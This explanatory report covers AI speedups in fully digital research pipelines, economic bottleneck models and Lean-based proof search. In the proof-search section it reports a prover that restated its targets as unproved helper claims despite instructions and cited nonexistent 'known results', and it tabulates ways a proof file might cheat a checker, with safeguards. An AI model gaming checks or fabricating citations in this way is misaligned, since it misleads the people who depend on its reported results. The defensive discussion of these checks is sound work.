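# Fully digital research pipelines and the speedups AI brings to them

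## What makes a research pipeline fully digital

A research pipeline is the chain of stages from choosing a problem to producing a result that someone uses. It is fully digital when a computer can both produce a candidate result and check it. The usual examples are formal mathematics, algorithm design, software, chip layout and AI research. In most sciences, at least one stage involves handling matter or waiting for a physical process, such as cells dividing or a furnace taking hours to heat and cool. In fully digital fields, an AI system can repeatedly produce and check results without waiting for a laboratory, which is the main reason to expect AI to speed up research there sooner than elsewhere.

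The pipeline has six stages. First, someone chooses a problem. Second, someone writes a specification, the exact statement of what a candidate must satisfy. The third stage, generation, produces the candidate, which may be a proof, a program or a recipe. Fourth, a checker accepts the candidate, rejects it or scores it. In the fifth stage, acceptance, people decide whether the result answers the original question and adds anything new. In the sixth, they use it. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead lists eight stages, from the first idea to posters and talks, which suits academic papers but fits less well where the end product is a chip or a program.

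A research pipeline counts as fully digital if generation and checking are both computations, even if its other steps are not. The checker matters more, because generation is increasingly a computation in every field. Even in biology, planning an experiment is now quick. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of how well AI models plan the copying of DNA in cells, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drafted a laboratory protocol in a median of one to eight minutes, at $0.57 to $2.08 an attempt. Fewer than half of the attempts passed, so someone still has to find out which protocols work.

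### One cycle in a laboratory and one in mathematics

Smith, Wong and colleagues document a laboratory cycle in unusual detail in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5, a language model from August 2025, to a robotic laboratory. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells.

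The mathematical cycle comes from *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026). The system it describes, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a compiler checks every logical step. One of its targets was number 125 in the catalogue of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. The problem concerns sums of two whole numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. It asks whether the share of whole numbers that are such sums stays above some fixed positive minimum as one counts higher. The question had been open since 1996, and the answer is no.

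| Stage | Cell-free protein synthesis (Smith and colleagues) | Erdős problem 125 (Tsoukalas and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | A widely used process with a published cost record of $698 per gram | The team ran its system on all 353 Erdős problems that had a Lean statement |
| Specification | Dollars per gram of one test protein; a program rejects designs the robots cannot carry out | A statement in Lean; "density" had to become "lower density" |
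| Generation | GPT-5 designs plates of 78 mixtures | Bursts of reasoning of one to five minutes, plus calls to a specialised prover of three to ten minutes |
| Checking | Usually 20 hours of incubation, up to 30 when the laboratory is busy | Lean compiles the draft after every turn |
| Acceptance | The team retests the best mixtures in larger vessels, partly by hand, for another 20 hours | Experts compare the Lean statement with the original question |
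| Use | One new mixture makes nine of twelve other proteins in detectable amounts | The team publishes the proof |
| Whole run | Six months; cost falls to $422 per gram | A few hundred dollars for each solved problem |

Incubation took only five of the six months' days, if all the plates in a round incubated together: six rounds of 20 hours each. The rest of the time went to running plates through the robots and to staff work, which included changing stock solutions that dispensed badly, buying chemicals that GPT-5 had requested and preparing a better cell extract. The last three rounds took two months, or about three weeks each. A newer model might need fewer rounds, but it would not make this handling any faster.

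A single test is also inexpensive. The earlier record recipe cost $1,676 per litre, so a 20-microlitre test uses about three cents' worth of ingredients. At that price, ingredients for the experiment's nearly 150,000 measurements would cost roughly $5,000, not including plates, machine time and staff. Model use for the proof-search system in *VERITAS* (2026) cost less than one cent per theorem on a benchmark of 244 theorems. The two pipelines differ far more in waiting time than in the price of a test.

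In one logged episode on problem 125, the agent went from a failed attempt to a successful one in less time than it takes to set up a plate. It reasoned for five minutes, wrote a plan and passed the open steps to AlphaProof, an older DeepMind prover. Ten minutes later, AlphaProof had proved all but one. The agent took a minute and a half to decide that the remaining claim was too big and split it into three smaller ones. After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved everything in under three minutes.

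The size of a laboratory round tempers the contrast. A round is slow, but the last one tested 7,809 mixtures. The mathematical figures cover only solved problems. AlphaProof Nexus failed on 344 of the 353 it tried, and the few hundred dollars per solved problem exclude the cost of those failures. The full search also took longer than a single episode, lasting hours or days according to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*. Gergely Bérczi, one of the university's mathematicians, picked suitable problems, validated solutions and helped write human-readable versions of the proofs.

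However, cell-free synthesis is quick for a biology experiment. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists what slows most biomedical projects: 12 to 18 months from grant application to award, many months to breed mice with the right genes, and more months for ethics and safety approvals. The protein experiment involved no animals or patients, and two companies paid for it themselves.

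### What a computational checker changes

Lean gives the same result on the same file every time, so a proof needs to be checked only once. In the first round of laboratory work, however, Smith and colleagues found that copies of one mixture on the same plate varied by more than 40 percent, and the typical variation was still 17 percent after they improved the stock solutions. Each mixture therefore took up four wells. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes single experiments in biology as noisy and treats large numbers of tests as the remedy.

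A computational checker can also run on many computers at once. To compare designs, Tsoukalas and colleagues launched 100 independent attempts at each of the nine problems they had solved. In *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, Meyer compares A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley that worked through 58 target compounds in 17 days, with Kosmos, an AI system that analyses a dataset with 200 agent runs in up to half a day. These counts aren't directly comparable, because analysing existing data is a different job from making a new compound. But Meyer is right that Kosmos is faster because its experiments are computations, while A-Lab's need a furnace.

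The third change is in how developers build the AI. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) cites several families of theorem provers that learned from a proof checker's feedback. A laboratory can supply such scores too, and Smith and colleagues argue that the data theirs produced in six months was enough for this kind of training.

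Without a computational checker, experts have to check the results. Google DeepMind had an AI system write ordinary prose solutions to open Erdős problems. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that only 6.5 percent of the 200 candidate solutions people graded were "meaningfully correct", so experts had to read about fifteen for every good one.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned observations of this sort into a general rule. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from tasks that are much easier to check than to solve, such as a sudoku. The "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. Wei gives five conditions:

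1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a verdict takes seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the checker at once.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward: the checker can rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Lean meets the first four conditions but fails the fifth, a graded reward, because a proof either compiles or it doesn't. DeepMind's team had to work around this by having a cheaper model rank unfinished proofs against one another, much as chess ratings rank players. The protein experiment has an excellent graded reward, dollars per gram, but it is slow and its results are noisy.

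Wei's law is a rule of thumb, supported mainly by the fact that AI has solved most popular benchmarks and nearly all of them meet the first four conditions. Wei notes that a benchmark that failed those conditions would struggle to become popular, so the sample is partly selected. More important here, the law is about training AI and does not extend to economic value. Wei's examples include finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons, which meets all five conditions although hardly anyone needs the answer, and checking whether a new diet improves people's health, which takes years but could matter to millions.

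### What the checkers leave out

Every check, including a physical one, tests a stand-in for what people want. For example, the record recipe of $698 per gram yields about ten times as much protein in a small tube as on the plates the robots use, so a good score on a plate is only a rough guide to a recipe's yield elsewhere. Ding and colleagues rank checks by how far one can trust them, with formal proof checkers at the top, program tests and physical measurements below them, and a model's own assessment near the bottom. A more useful way to compare whole fields is by how much of the goal their checks leave out.

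Mathematics leaves the least outside the automated check. A proof that compiles is correct, but it may prove the wrong statement. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributors to the collection from which DeepMind took its Erdős problems have corrected 291 statements that did not express the intended mathematics. An audit of 100 statements found at least 14 with such errors, though only three of those made the problem weaker than intended. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI prover that "disproved" the Poincaré conjecture, a theorem since 2003, because the Lean version of the conjecture lacked a hypothesis. People therefore inspect every result on an open problem in the collection. Compiling a proof also doesn't show that the result is new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that when DeepMind screened 700 supposedly open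 Erdős problems, the 13 successes included answers already in the literature.

In algorithm design, the checker runs a program and scores it. For a pure puzzle such as circle packing, the score is the goal, so the result needs no further test in practice. *optimize_anything* (2026) used an automated search to improve a circle-packing program for $6. But a program that assigns jobs to servers is scored on a sample of jobs, and it may perform differently in use if future jobs don't resemble that sample.

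Software has a larger gap. Tests cover what the developers thought of, and as Kong and colleagues point out, AI-written research code can run without errors and still implement the wrong algorithm. Tests also can't establish in advance whether users will find the program confusing or simply not want it.

Programs can verify that a chip layout obeys the manufacturer's rules and estimate how fast the chip will run and how much power it will draw. Confirming those estimates requires manufacturing the chip, which takes months, and an error found at that point is costly.

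AI research fits awkwardly at the end of this scale. Its experiments are entirely computational, but they need computing power, often in very large amounts. In one run in *optimize_anything*, a model improved an agent for solving ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles. Running the agent cost $144, and the model's reflections about how to improve it cost 70 cents. Researchers save money by testing ideas on small models, but those tests don't show whether a gain holds in a large one. Checking a result also requires good records. Of 24 automated research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, mostly in AI research, only 38 percent came with the random seeds or logs that someone else would need to reproduce a run.

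In all five fields, AI can make generation and checking much faster while the stages around them continue at their old pace. A speedup is the new rate of progress divided by the old one, and its size depends on whether one measures a single task, a whole field or the economy. Meyer expects science to accelerate unevenly, depending on how physical the experiments are. To conclude from this that mathematics, software and AI research will also lead economic growth, one must assume that faster cycles bring more results into use and that those results are worth a lot to the rest of the economy.

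## How unautomated stages limit the speed of a whole field

When AI speeds up only some stages of a research pipeline, the other stages put a ceiling on the speed of the whole. The usual way to calculate that ceiling comes from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl considered how much faster a program runs when extra processors share part of its work. Let p be the fraction of the total time that goes to the part one can accelerate, and let that part become S times faster. A job that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − p) + p/S, so Amdahl's law is

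speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/S)

However large S becomes, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − p).

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies the law to whole fields. He supposes that thinking and routine labour account for perhaps 90 percent of what holds pure mathematics back, which would limit the speedup from AI to a factor of 10. In commercial aviation, where engineers have to build prototypes, run thousands of hours of physical tests and convince regulators, he puts the share at perhaps 30 percent, which would limit the speedup to about 1.4. Both shares are guesses for the sake of argument. Once the work AI can't help with dominates, more powerful AI makes little difference. For example, if AI can help with 40 percent of the work, making that part 90 times faster gives an overall speedup of 1.65, and making it infinitely fast gives 1.67.

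Applying the law can also correct a wrong impression of which stage is slow. OpenAI and Ginkgo's six-month protein project would have been less than 3 percent shorter if incubation had taken no time.

Amdahl's law assumes that everything outside the accelerated part stays the same. That is reasonable for a program on a given machine, but less so for a laboratory, which can move the money it saves on one stage to another.

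### A model of research with a budget

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Northwestern University economist Benjamin Jones also accounts for a research team's budget. He treats research as a large set of tasks, all of which people can do and some of which machines can do. These machines include AI, centrifuges, telescopes and particle accelerators. The team divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make progress as fast as possible.

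How much AI helps then depends on the share of tasks that machines do, on how productive they are at those tasks, and on how strongly the tasks depend on one another. Jones calls the strength of this dependence θ (theta). It enters the equation for the rate of progress as follows:

Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [ ∫ r(j)^θ dj ]^(1/θ), with θ below zero

Z is whatever the research should improve, such as the efficiency of solar cells or survival with a certain cancer, and Ż is how fast it improves. The output of task j is r(j), and the integral runs over all tasks, which Jones spreads evenly between 0 and 1, so the bracket is a kind of average of the team's output across tasks. ζ is a constant, and φ (phi) determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The rate of progress is therefore this average, adjusted for how far the field has already come.

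The value of θ determines which average it is. At θ = 1 it is the arithmetic mean, and plenty of one task makes up for a shortage of another. At θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, in which low values count for much more than high ones. As θ falls towards minus infinity, only the lowest value counts. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gave an example from cancer research in which half the tasks have a productivity of one and the other half become infinitely productive. The arithmetic mean is then infinite, but the harmonic mean is only two. Jones said, "Bottlenecks kill infinities." The elasticity of substitution at θ = −1 is one half, so more of one task makes up only poorly for less of another.

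Amdahl's law also takes a harmonic mean of the parts' speeds, so at θ = −1 the two approaches differ only in what happens to the money.

### Why moving money raises the ceiling

Labour accounts for about two thirds of research spending in American and OECD statistics, so Jones usually assigns the other third to machines. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the rate of progress would rise by a factor of 2.25 with θ = −1. Amdahl's law, with p equal to one third, gives a factor of only 1.5.

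A hypothetical project shows where the difference comes from. It lasts 12 months and costs $3 million. Machine work takes four months and $1 million, and human work takes eight months and $2 million. The time and money are split in the same proportion because, at θ = −1, that is the result of spending the money well. If the machine work becomes instant and free, the project takes eight months, which gives Amdahl's speedup of 1.5. But the team can also use the $1 million it saves to increase its staff by half, which cuts the human work to five and a third months. The project then runs 2.25 times as fast as it did originally, which is 1.5 squared. As long as θ is −1, every ceiling in Jones's model is the square of Amdahl's.

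Much of the non-labour third, however, pays for buildings, materials and instruments such as centrifuges, which better AI does not improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and becomes infinitely good at those, the rate of progress rises by a factor of 1.44.

Most of these gains come long before the machines are infinitely good. In the case with the 2.25 ceiling, machines that are ten times better give a speedup of 1.7, and machines that are a hundred times better give 2.0. For very small improvements, the effect is proportional to the machines' share of spending. That share is a third here, so machines that are 1 percent better raise the rate of progress by a third of a percent. The effect shrinks as the machines improve, because the team spends less of its budget on them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Jones for the same pattern inside AI companies,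 where each extra unit of compute for running AI models adds less to research if that compute grows much faster than the human workforce.

### A digital field and a wet-lab field

Much larger gains are possible when AI also takes over tasks that people do now. With infinitely good machines and θ = −1, the ceiling is 1/(hs)², where h is the share of present human tasks that people keep and s is labour's original share of spending, two thirds. If AI takes over 25 percent of the human tasks, hs is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the ceiling is 4. If AI takes over 90 percent, hs is 1/10 × 2/3 = 1/15, and the ceiling is 225.

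Jones expects enormous gains where thinking makes up nearly all the work, as in pure mathematics or software design, and modest gains where experiments do, as in drug development or particle physics. The 90 percent case can therefore represent a digital field, and the 25 percent case a wet-lab field, which works with cells, liquids and chemicals. These percentages are illustrative, not measured. The table compares the ceilings for the two cases. Its last column applies Jones's formula to machines that become a hundred times better rather than infinitely good, and assumes, as Jones's examples do, that machines start with half of all tasks.

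| What AI does | Ceiling if money stays where it was (Amdahl) | Ceiling if money moves (Jones) | Speedup with machines 100 times better, if money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves half of the present machine tasks | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.4 |
| Improves all present machine tasks | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.0 |
| Also takes over 25 percent of human tasks (wet-lab field) | 2 | 4 | 3.4 |
| Also takes over 90 percent of human tasks (digital field) | 15 | 225 | 59 |

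The figure of 225 generously assumes that every machine task, including the work of instruments, becomes infinitely productive. If half of the present machine tasks stay as they are, Jones's formula gives a ceiling of about 18 for the digital field, while the wet-lab ceiling falls only from 4 to 2.25. Once people do very little, the work left to instruments becomes the main obstacle. This may not matter much in mathematics, where the only instruments are computers. It matters more in AI research, where computing power for experiments may be the scarce input, as *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues.

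The digital ceiling is just as sensitive to the amount of human work that remains. It is 56 if AI takes over 80 percent of human tasks, 225 at 90 percent and 900 at 95 percent. In a fully digital pipeline, the leftover tasks include choosing problems, checking that a specification asks the right question and finding out whether anyone wants the result. People who disagree slightly about how much of this work AI can do will therefore disagree widely about how fast the field can go.

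Jones calculates that, with θ = −1, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible, however good the AI is. If it takes over 60 percent, machines must also become roughly a hundred times as productive. If it takes over 80 percent, they must become roughly ten times as productive.

Automating more tasks isn't enough for a large speedup either. Suppose machines do half of all tasks for a third of the spending, then take over the rest without getting any better. Progress would speed up by 2.25 times. If the machines were barely cheaper than people, progress would not speed up at all, because the team would get the same work for the same money.

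### Staff shortages and waiting times

In Jones's model, a team can always get more of a slow task done by adding people, and 50% more people do 50% more work. This is plausible when a stage is short of staff. A mathematics group with a backlog of Lean statements to inspect can hire more mathematicians, and a software company can assign more engineers to code review.

Spending more money doesn't shorten a fixed waiting time. If the cells need 20 hours in the incubator, adding people won't make them ready sooner. If the eight months of human work in the invented project had been waiting instead, the extra $1 million would have saved no time, and the speedup would have stayed at the 1.5 given by Amdahl's law. By the same reasoning, a wet-lab field whose remaining work is all waiting can speed up by a factor of at most 2, not 4.

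Many stages fall somewhere between these two cases. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI agents, recalls Brooks's law from software engineering, under which adding people to a late project also increases the time they spend communicating. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for a related problem in AI research. Researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate one another's work, so doubling their output less than doubles the rate of progress.

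A waiting time limits how soon a project ends, but not how many projects can run at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites Gustafson's law, the standard reply to Amdahl in computing, according to which people with more processors tend to take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. Similarly, a drug company that saves money on design could run more drug programmes at once. The field would then produce more drugs a year, although no single drug would arrive earlier. The gain is smaller where each experiment depends on the result of the last one, as it did in the protein experiment.

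### How well the evidence supports the numbers

Everything above uses θ = −1. The main support for that value is a 2019 study in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, θ was below zero in every field and close to −1 in the median field. But they studied differences between the people on research teams, not between machines. Jones argues that the same principles apply to both. That is an extrapolation, and a slow machine may not hold a project back in the same way as a weak colleague, since other team members can sometimes cover for a colleague but can't do the work of a particle accelerator.

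This uncertainty doesn't matter very much for the wet-lab field, where the ceiling is 2.8 with θ = −2, which means stronger bottlenecks, and 8 with θ = −1/2. For the digital field, the same change moves the ceiling from 58 to 3,375. We can therefore put some trust in the conclusion that a field with mostly physical tasks will speed up by a single-digit factor, but very little in the number 225, except as a suggestion that a digital field could go much faster.

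Jones also appeals to history. A computer can invert the matrix for one large regression in a minute, a task that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of the economy has not accelerated nearly as much. Bronwyn Hall, an economist who commented on the paper, points to particle physics, where computers transformed key tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. These cases are good evidence against a θ of zero or above, because a vast improvement in one task would then have raised progress without limit. They don't show whether θ is closer to −1/2 or −2, because if matrix algebra was only a small part of an economist's work, speeding it up would have had a modest effect in either case. Jones also conceded in the talk that it is hard to say how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

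A better test would directly vary how much help research teams get from AI. Jones suggests using AI benchmarks for this, such as PaperBench, in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers and are graded on 8,316 separate parts of the work. The best system scored 21 percent in 2025. Researchers could compare the cost of AI and human work on each part, then give teams more or less AI help with particular parts and measure how much faster they finish. The comparison would show which tasks AI can take over, and the experiment would give an estimate of θ for machines.

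How much of a research process AI can take over also depends on its reliability. An exam grade is an average, so a model can score very well with 2 percent of its answers wrong, but a rocket missing 2 percent of its parts may not fly. Jones concludes that benchmark scores overstate how much AI can take over, and that AI systems able to verify their own work could take over more. In digital fields, computational checkers already do much of this verification. Google DeepMind's prover failed on nearly all the Erdős problems it tried, but Lean rejected the failed proofs, so mathematicians did not have to find the mistakes in them. An AI that usually fails can therefore still take over the generation stage in mathematics. The same failure rate would be unworkable in fields where each wrong answer uses up three weeks in a laboratory.

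The ceilings also describe only the initial effect of better AI. The later effect depends on φ. If φ is negative, each advance makes the next one harder, and the faster pace slows down again. For outcomes measured as percentage growth, the boost fades whenever φ is below one. Jones cites evidence that φ is below one for both economic growth and Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips. For example, if φ is zero and research spending stays constant, a field that suddenly moves four times as fast returns to its old percentage growth rate once its outcome has quadrupled.

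Jones also simplifies by setting the share of automated tasks by hand, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* ties it to AI progress. In that paper, each 1 percent advance in AI technology reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do by a fixed percentage and raises how much research a unit of compute can do. Better AI then raises the limit on the field's speed and brings the field closer to that limit. But the human share does not have to shrink, because, as Hall observes, new tools can create new tasks for people.

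Finally, the size of any speedup depends on how broadly one defines the outcome. DeepMind's AlphaFold has immensely sped up predicting the shapes of proteins, but that is only one of many steps in producing a new cancer drug, and most of the others are experiments. Jones adds that the economy averages across industries in much the same way, so slow industries place a second limit on the total.

### A model in which the stages multiply

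Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe research in a way that seems to have no bottlenecks at all. They divide it into four stages: finding a question, having an idea, designing something to test, and testing it. The productivity of science, ω (omega), is the product of the four:

ω = α · β · γ · δ

In the search for a drug, the question might be why no known molecule binds to a malfunctioning protein. The idea is a family of molecules that might bind, the design is one molecule from that family, and the test shows whether it binds. α is the chance that the team comes up with a question in a given period, β measures how good the team is at finding ideas, γ is the chance that a test succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run per unit of time. Because the four numbers are multiplied together, doubling any of them doubles the result. By contrast, in Jones's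 model, when machines account for a third of spending, doubling the productivity of all machines raises the rate of progress by only 23 percent.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because this model also has limits, which the simple product does not show. Both α and γ are probabilities, so they cannot rise above one. If one test in ten succeeds today, perfect designs can raise productivity at most tenfold. The idea stage has a similar limit. Agrawal and colleagues treat the chance of finding an idea as proportional to β, which is accurate only while that chance is small. In their full formula, if a team with a 10 percent chance becomes ten times better at searching, its chance rises to about 65 percent.

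The product also measures output per scientist, not speed. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a team always has enough people to carry out its tests. When designs improve or testing gets faster, productivity rises because the team needs fewer people. Patients would not necessarily get the drug any sooner.

In the staged model of Agrawal and colleagues, a better early stage can reduce the work of a slow later one, because better design means fewer tests. In Jones's model, fast design only frees up money for testing, which stays as slow as before. An AI that had found the protein experiment's best recipe in three rounds instead of six would have roughly halved the length of the project without making any round faster. At least one round would still be needed, because someone has to test the recipe. This is perhaps the best reason to hope that physical fields can speed up more than Amdahl's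 law allows, since cutting rounds saves time even when the wait in each round is fixed.

The two models also make different assumptions about human work. Jones allows the human share of tasks to fall to any level, including zero. Agrawal and colleagues assume that human judgement will remain essential to parts of the process for roughly the next ten years, and they focus on AI as a tool that helps scientists. In their view, AI systems in mathematics already help design proofs and Lean checks them, while people choose which conjectures are worth proving and judge whether a finished result adds anything to the field.

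## Formal mathematics: finding proofs and checking them by computer

With Lean, a computer checks proofs that experts would otherwise have to read line by line, which is a lot of work. First Proof, a project that tests AI on problems mathematicians have solved but not yet published, needed thirty referees to grade 39 prose solutions in its second round. Tom Adamczewski of the research group Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the online catalogue of Erdős problems, point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that the organisers must repeat this effort for every new AI system.

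### From a statement to a checked proof

A Lean project starts with the specification. These lines state that the square of an odd number is odd:

```
def IsOdd (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k : Nat, n = 2 * k + 1

theorem isOdd_square (n : Nat) : IsOdd n → IsOdd (n * n) := by
  sorry
```

The first line defines a natural number n as odd if n = 2k + 1 for some natural number k. The theorem to prove is that if n is odd, so is n × n. The word `sorry` is a placeholder for the proof. Lean compiles a file that contains it, but the theorem still lacks a proof.

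An AI model now has to replace `sorry` with tactics, which are commands that each carry out a step of the proof. The first step is to use the assumption that n is odd to get a k with n = 2k + 1. Lean then displays the remaining goal, which is to find a number m with n × n = 2m + 1. Suppose the model proposes m = 2k² + k and calls a tactic that does algebra. The left side is 4k² + 4k + 1 and the right side is 4k² + 2k + 1, so the tactic fails and Lean returns an error message with the unproved equation. The model can work out from this message that the right side is 2k too small. It then tries m = 2k² + 2k, which makes the two sides equal and completes the proof.

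Tactics can be long programs, and some have bugs. But each tactic has to produce a full proof in Lean's basic logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of that proof. A faulty tactic can therefore waste time, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel also has a bug. The kernel applies the same check whether a language model or a mathematician wrote the proof.

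AlphaProof Nexus, Google DeepMind's proof-search system, runs this loop on a much larger scale. If gaps remain when a burst of work ends, the model adds a comment to the file on what it has learned, and the next burst starts from that file. When the model passes a gap to the older prover AlphaProof, AlphaProof sometimes returns a disproof, which is also useful because it shows that the plan relied on a false claim.

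Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the best attempts on a sample of problems that the system failed to solve. Often the model had reduced the problem to one unproved helper statement that repeated the target in slightly different words. Instructions not to do this had no effect. In other attempts, it filled a gap with a "known result" that does not exist in the literature. A referee could easily miss either fault in a long prose proof, but in Lean the gap is still a `sorry`, so the file doesn't pass.

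### What a passed check leaves open

If someone mistyped the definition above as n = k + 1, every number except zero would be "odd", and Lean would still accept a proof of the theorem. The proof would be correct, but it would show only that the square of a nonzero number is nonzero.

Mistakes in real research are subtler. Erdős problem 125, which concerns sums of numbers with restricted digits, was originally worded in terms of "density". This usually means natural density, the share of whole numbers that belong to a set, provided the share approaches a limit as one counts higher. Lower density is the lowest value the share keeps coming close to, and it exists even when there is no limit. AlphaProof Nexus first found a proof that used natural density. The mathematicians then corrected the statement to lower density, and the system solved it again.

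For problem 741, the choice of definition matters more. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system disproved one part under natural density and proved it under upper density, while the lower-density version is still open. A similar ambiguity arose in a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's well-known list, which asks whether two families of functions are the same. The system settled the question for real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. Numerical experiments suggested a counterexample in the complex case, and the system proved that it works.

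Some safeguards against wrong statements are automatic. For conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), Tsoukalas and colleagues had a language model write the Lean statements, and required the prover to first prove that each formal definition gives the correct opening terms of its sequence. This catches many errors in the definitions but not in the conjectures themselves, so people still reviewed the results.

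Deliberate or accidental cheating is a different problem, and computers can do nearly all the work of detecting it. Comparator, a tool from the organisation that develops Lean, takes a trusted copy of the statement and an untrusted proof, and checks for ways the proof might fail to prove the statement. The table lists the main risks and the safeguards against them.

| What could go wrong | Safeguard |
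|---|---|
| The file proves a theorem that merely resembles the target | Comparator requires an identical statement |
| The file redefines a term so that the target becomes trivial | Every definition behind the statement must match the trusted copy |
| The proof assumes its conclusion, or contains `sorry` | Comparator permits only Lean's three standard axioms |
| The file switches off the kernel or goes around it | The kernel checks the whole proof again from the start |
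| The file runs harmful code while it compiles | Compilation takes place in a sealed-off environment |
| The kernel itself has a bug | Separately written checkers go through the same proof |
| The trusted statement asks the wrong question | People compare it with the original problem |

Only the last of these needs mathematical judgement. It is a far smaller job than refereeing, because a statement may be a few lines long when its proof is thousands.

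### How often the search succeeds

AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 Erdős statements (2.5 percent) and 44 of 492 OEIS conjectures (9 percent). It stopped searching on an Erdős statement if it had found no proof after 3,000 bursts of work. Two of the nine Erdős solutions answer parts of a 1970 question about whether an infinite set of whole numbers can be fairly dense if no member divides the sum of two larger ones.

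The nine statements come from seven problems, by Adamczewski and Bloom's count. The system settled four of the problems beyond dispute. Whether it settled Problem 741 depends on how one reads "density". Of the remaining two, it proved two of three parts of one and a variant of the other, and the main problem is still open in both cases.

After the search, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried a simpler agent on the same nine statements. It had Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean's error messages, but no AlphaProof and no shared pool of attempts, and it solved all nine. The full system was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others. AlphaProof alone solved none, and neither did the simple agent when it ran on smaller Gemini models. The general-purpose language model and Lean's feedback therefore seem to account for most of the success, and the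 search seems mainly to save money on hard problems. However, the comparison covers only problems that the full system had already solved, so it can't show whether the simple agent would have solved any of the other 344.

*OEIS Open* (2026) supports the simpler design. Its agent works on the same 492 conjectures with little more than a command line and a text editor. On the full set, it had a limit of $50 per conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom report that neither helper agents nor a large library of mathematics papers improved the agent's accuracy.

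When success rates are low, a company that tries hundreds of problems and announces only the few it solves gives the false impression that its AI solves whatever it attempts. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, complained about this in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, and about undisclosed costs and human help. Even published failures can be hard to interpret. For example, Google DeepMind's screening of 700 Erdős problems gives no true success rate, partly because, as *From Solvers to Research* explains, nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open.

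Many successes in early 2026 were on easy problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example of Erdős problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January but which turned out to have been on a 2012 Chinese team selection test. Problem 728 was open, but it was minor and could be solved with known methods.

*FrontierMath Erdős* was a response to these complaints. From the 652 problems still open, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Five AI models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247, in about 15 hours each. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

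Each solution cost under $250, but including the 66 failures raises the cost to about $10,000 per solution. Further attempts with bigger budgets brought the number of solved conjectures to five, at a total cost of more than $220,000, or $44,000 each. Luck also affects both cost and success. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts, at costs ranging from $47 to $271, while two other conjectures were each solved in only one attempt out of three.

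Selection makes AI look far more reliable than it is, but the successes are real. Bloom, who used to object to treating the catalogue as a measure of AI progress, regards the solutions of three famous problems in it as a turning point. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved one of these, the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. $10,000 is also a modest price for a result that merits a good paper, even if nobody can predict which of the 68 results it will be.

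### Three cases of speed

Fermat's last theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, shows what AI can do for checking alone. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, so the task was to write a known result in Lean. Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026) reported in September that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had done it. By Anthropic's count, the formalisation contains 29,511 theorems in about 13 million lines. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard leads a human project with the same goal. A June 2026 talk from Lean (2026) lists that project among the large formalisation projects, but not among the completed ones.

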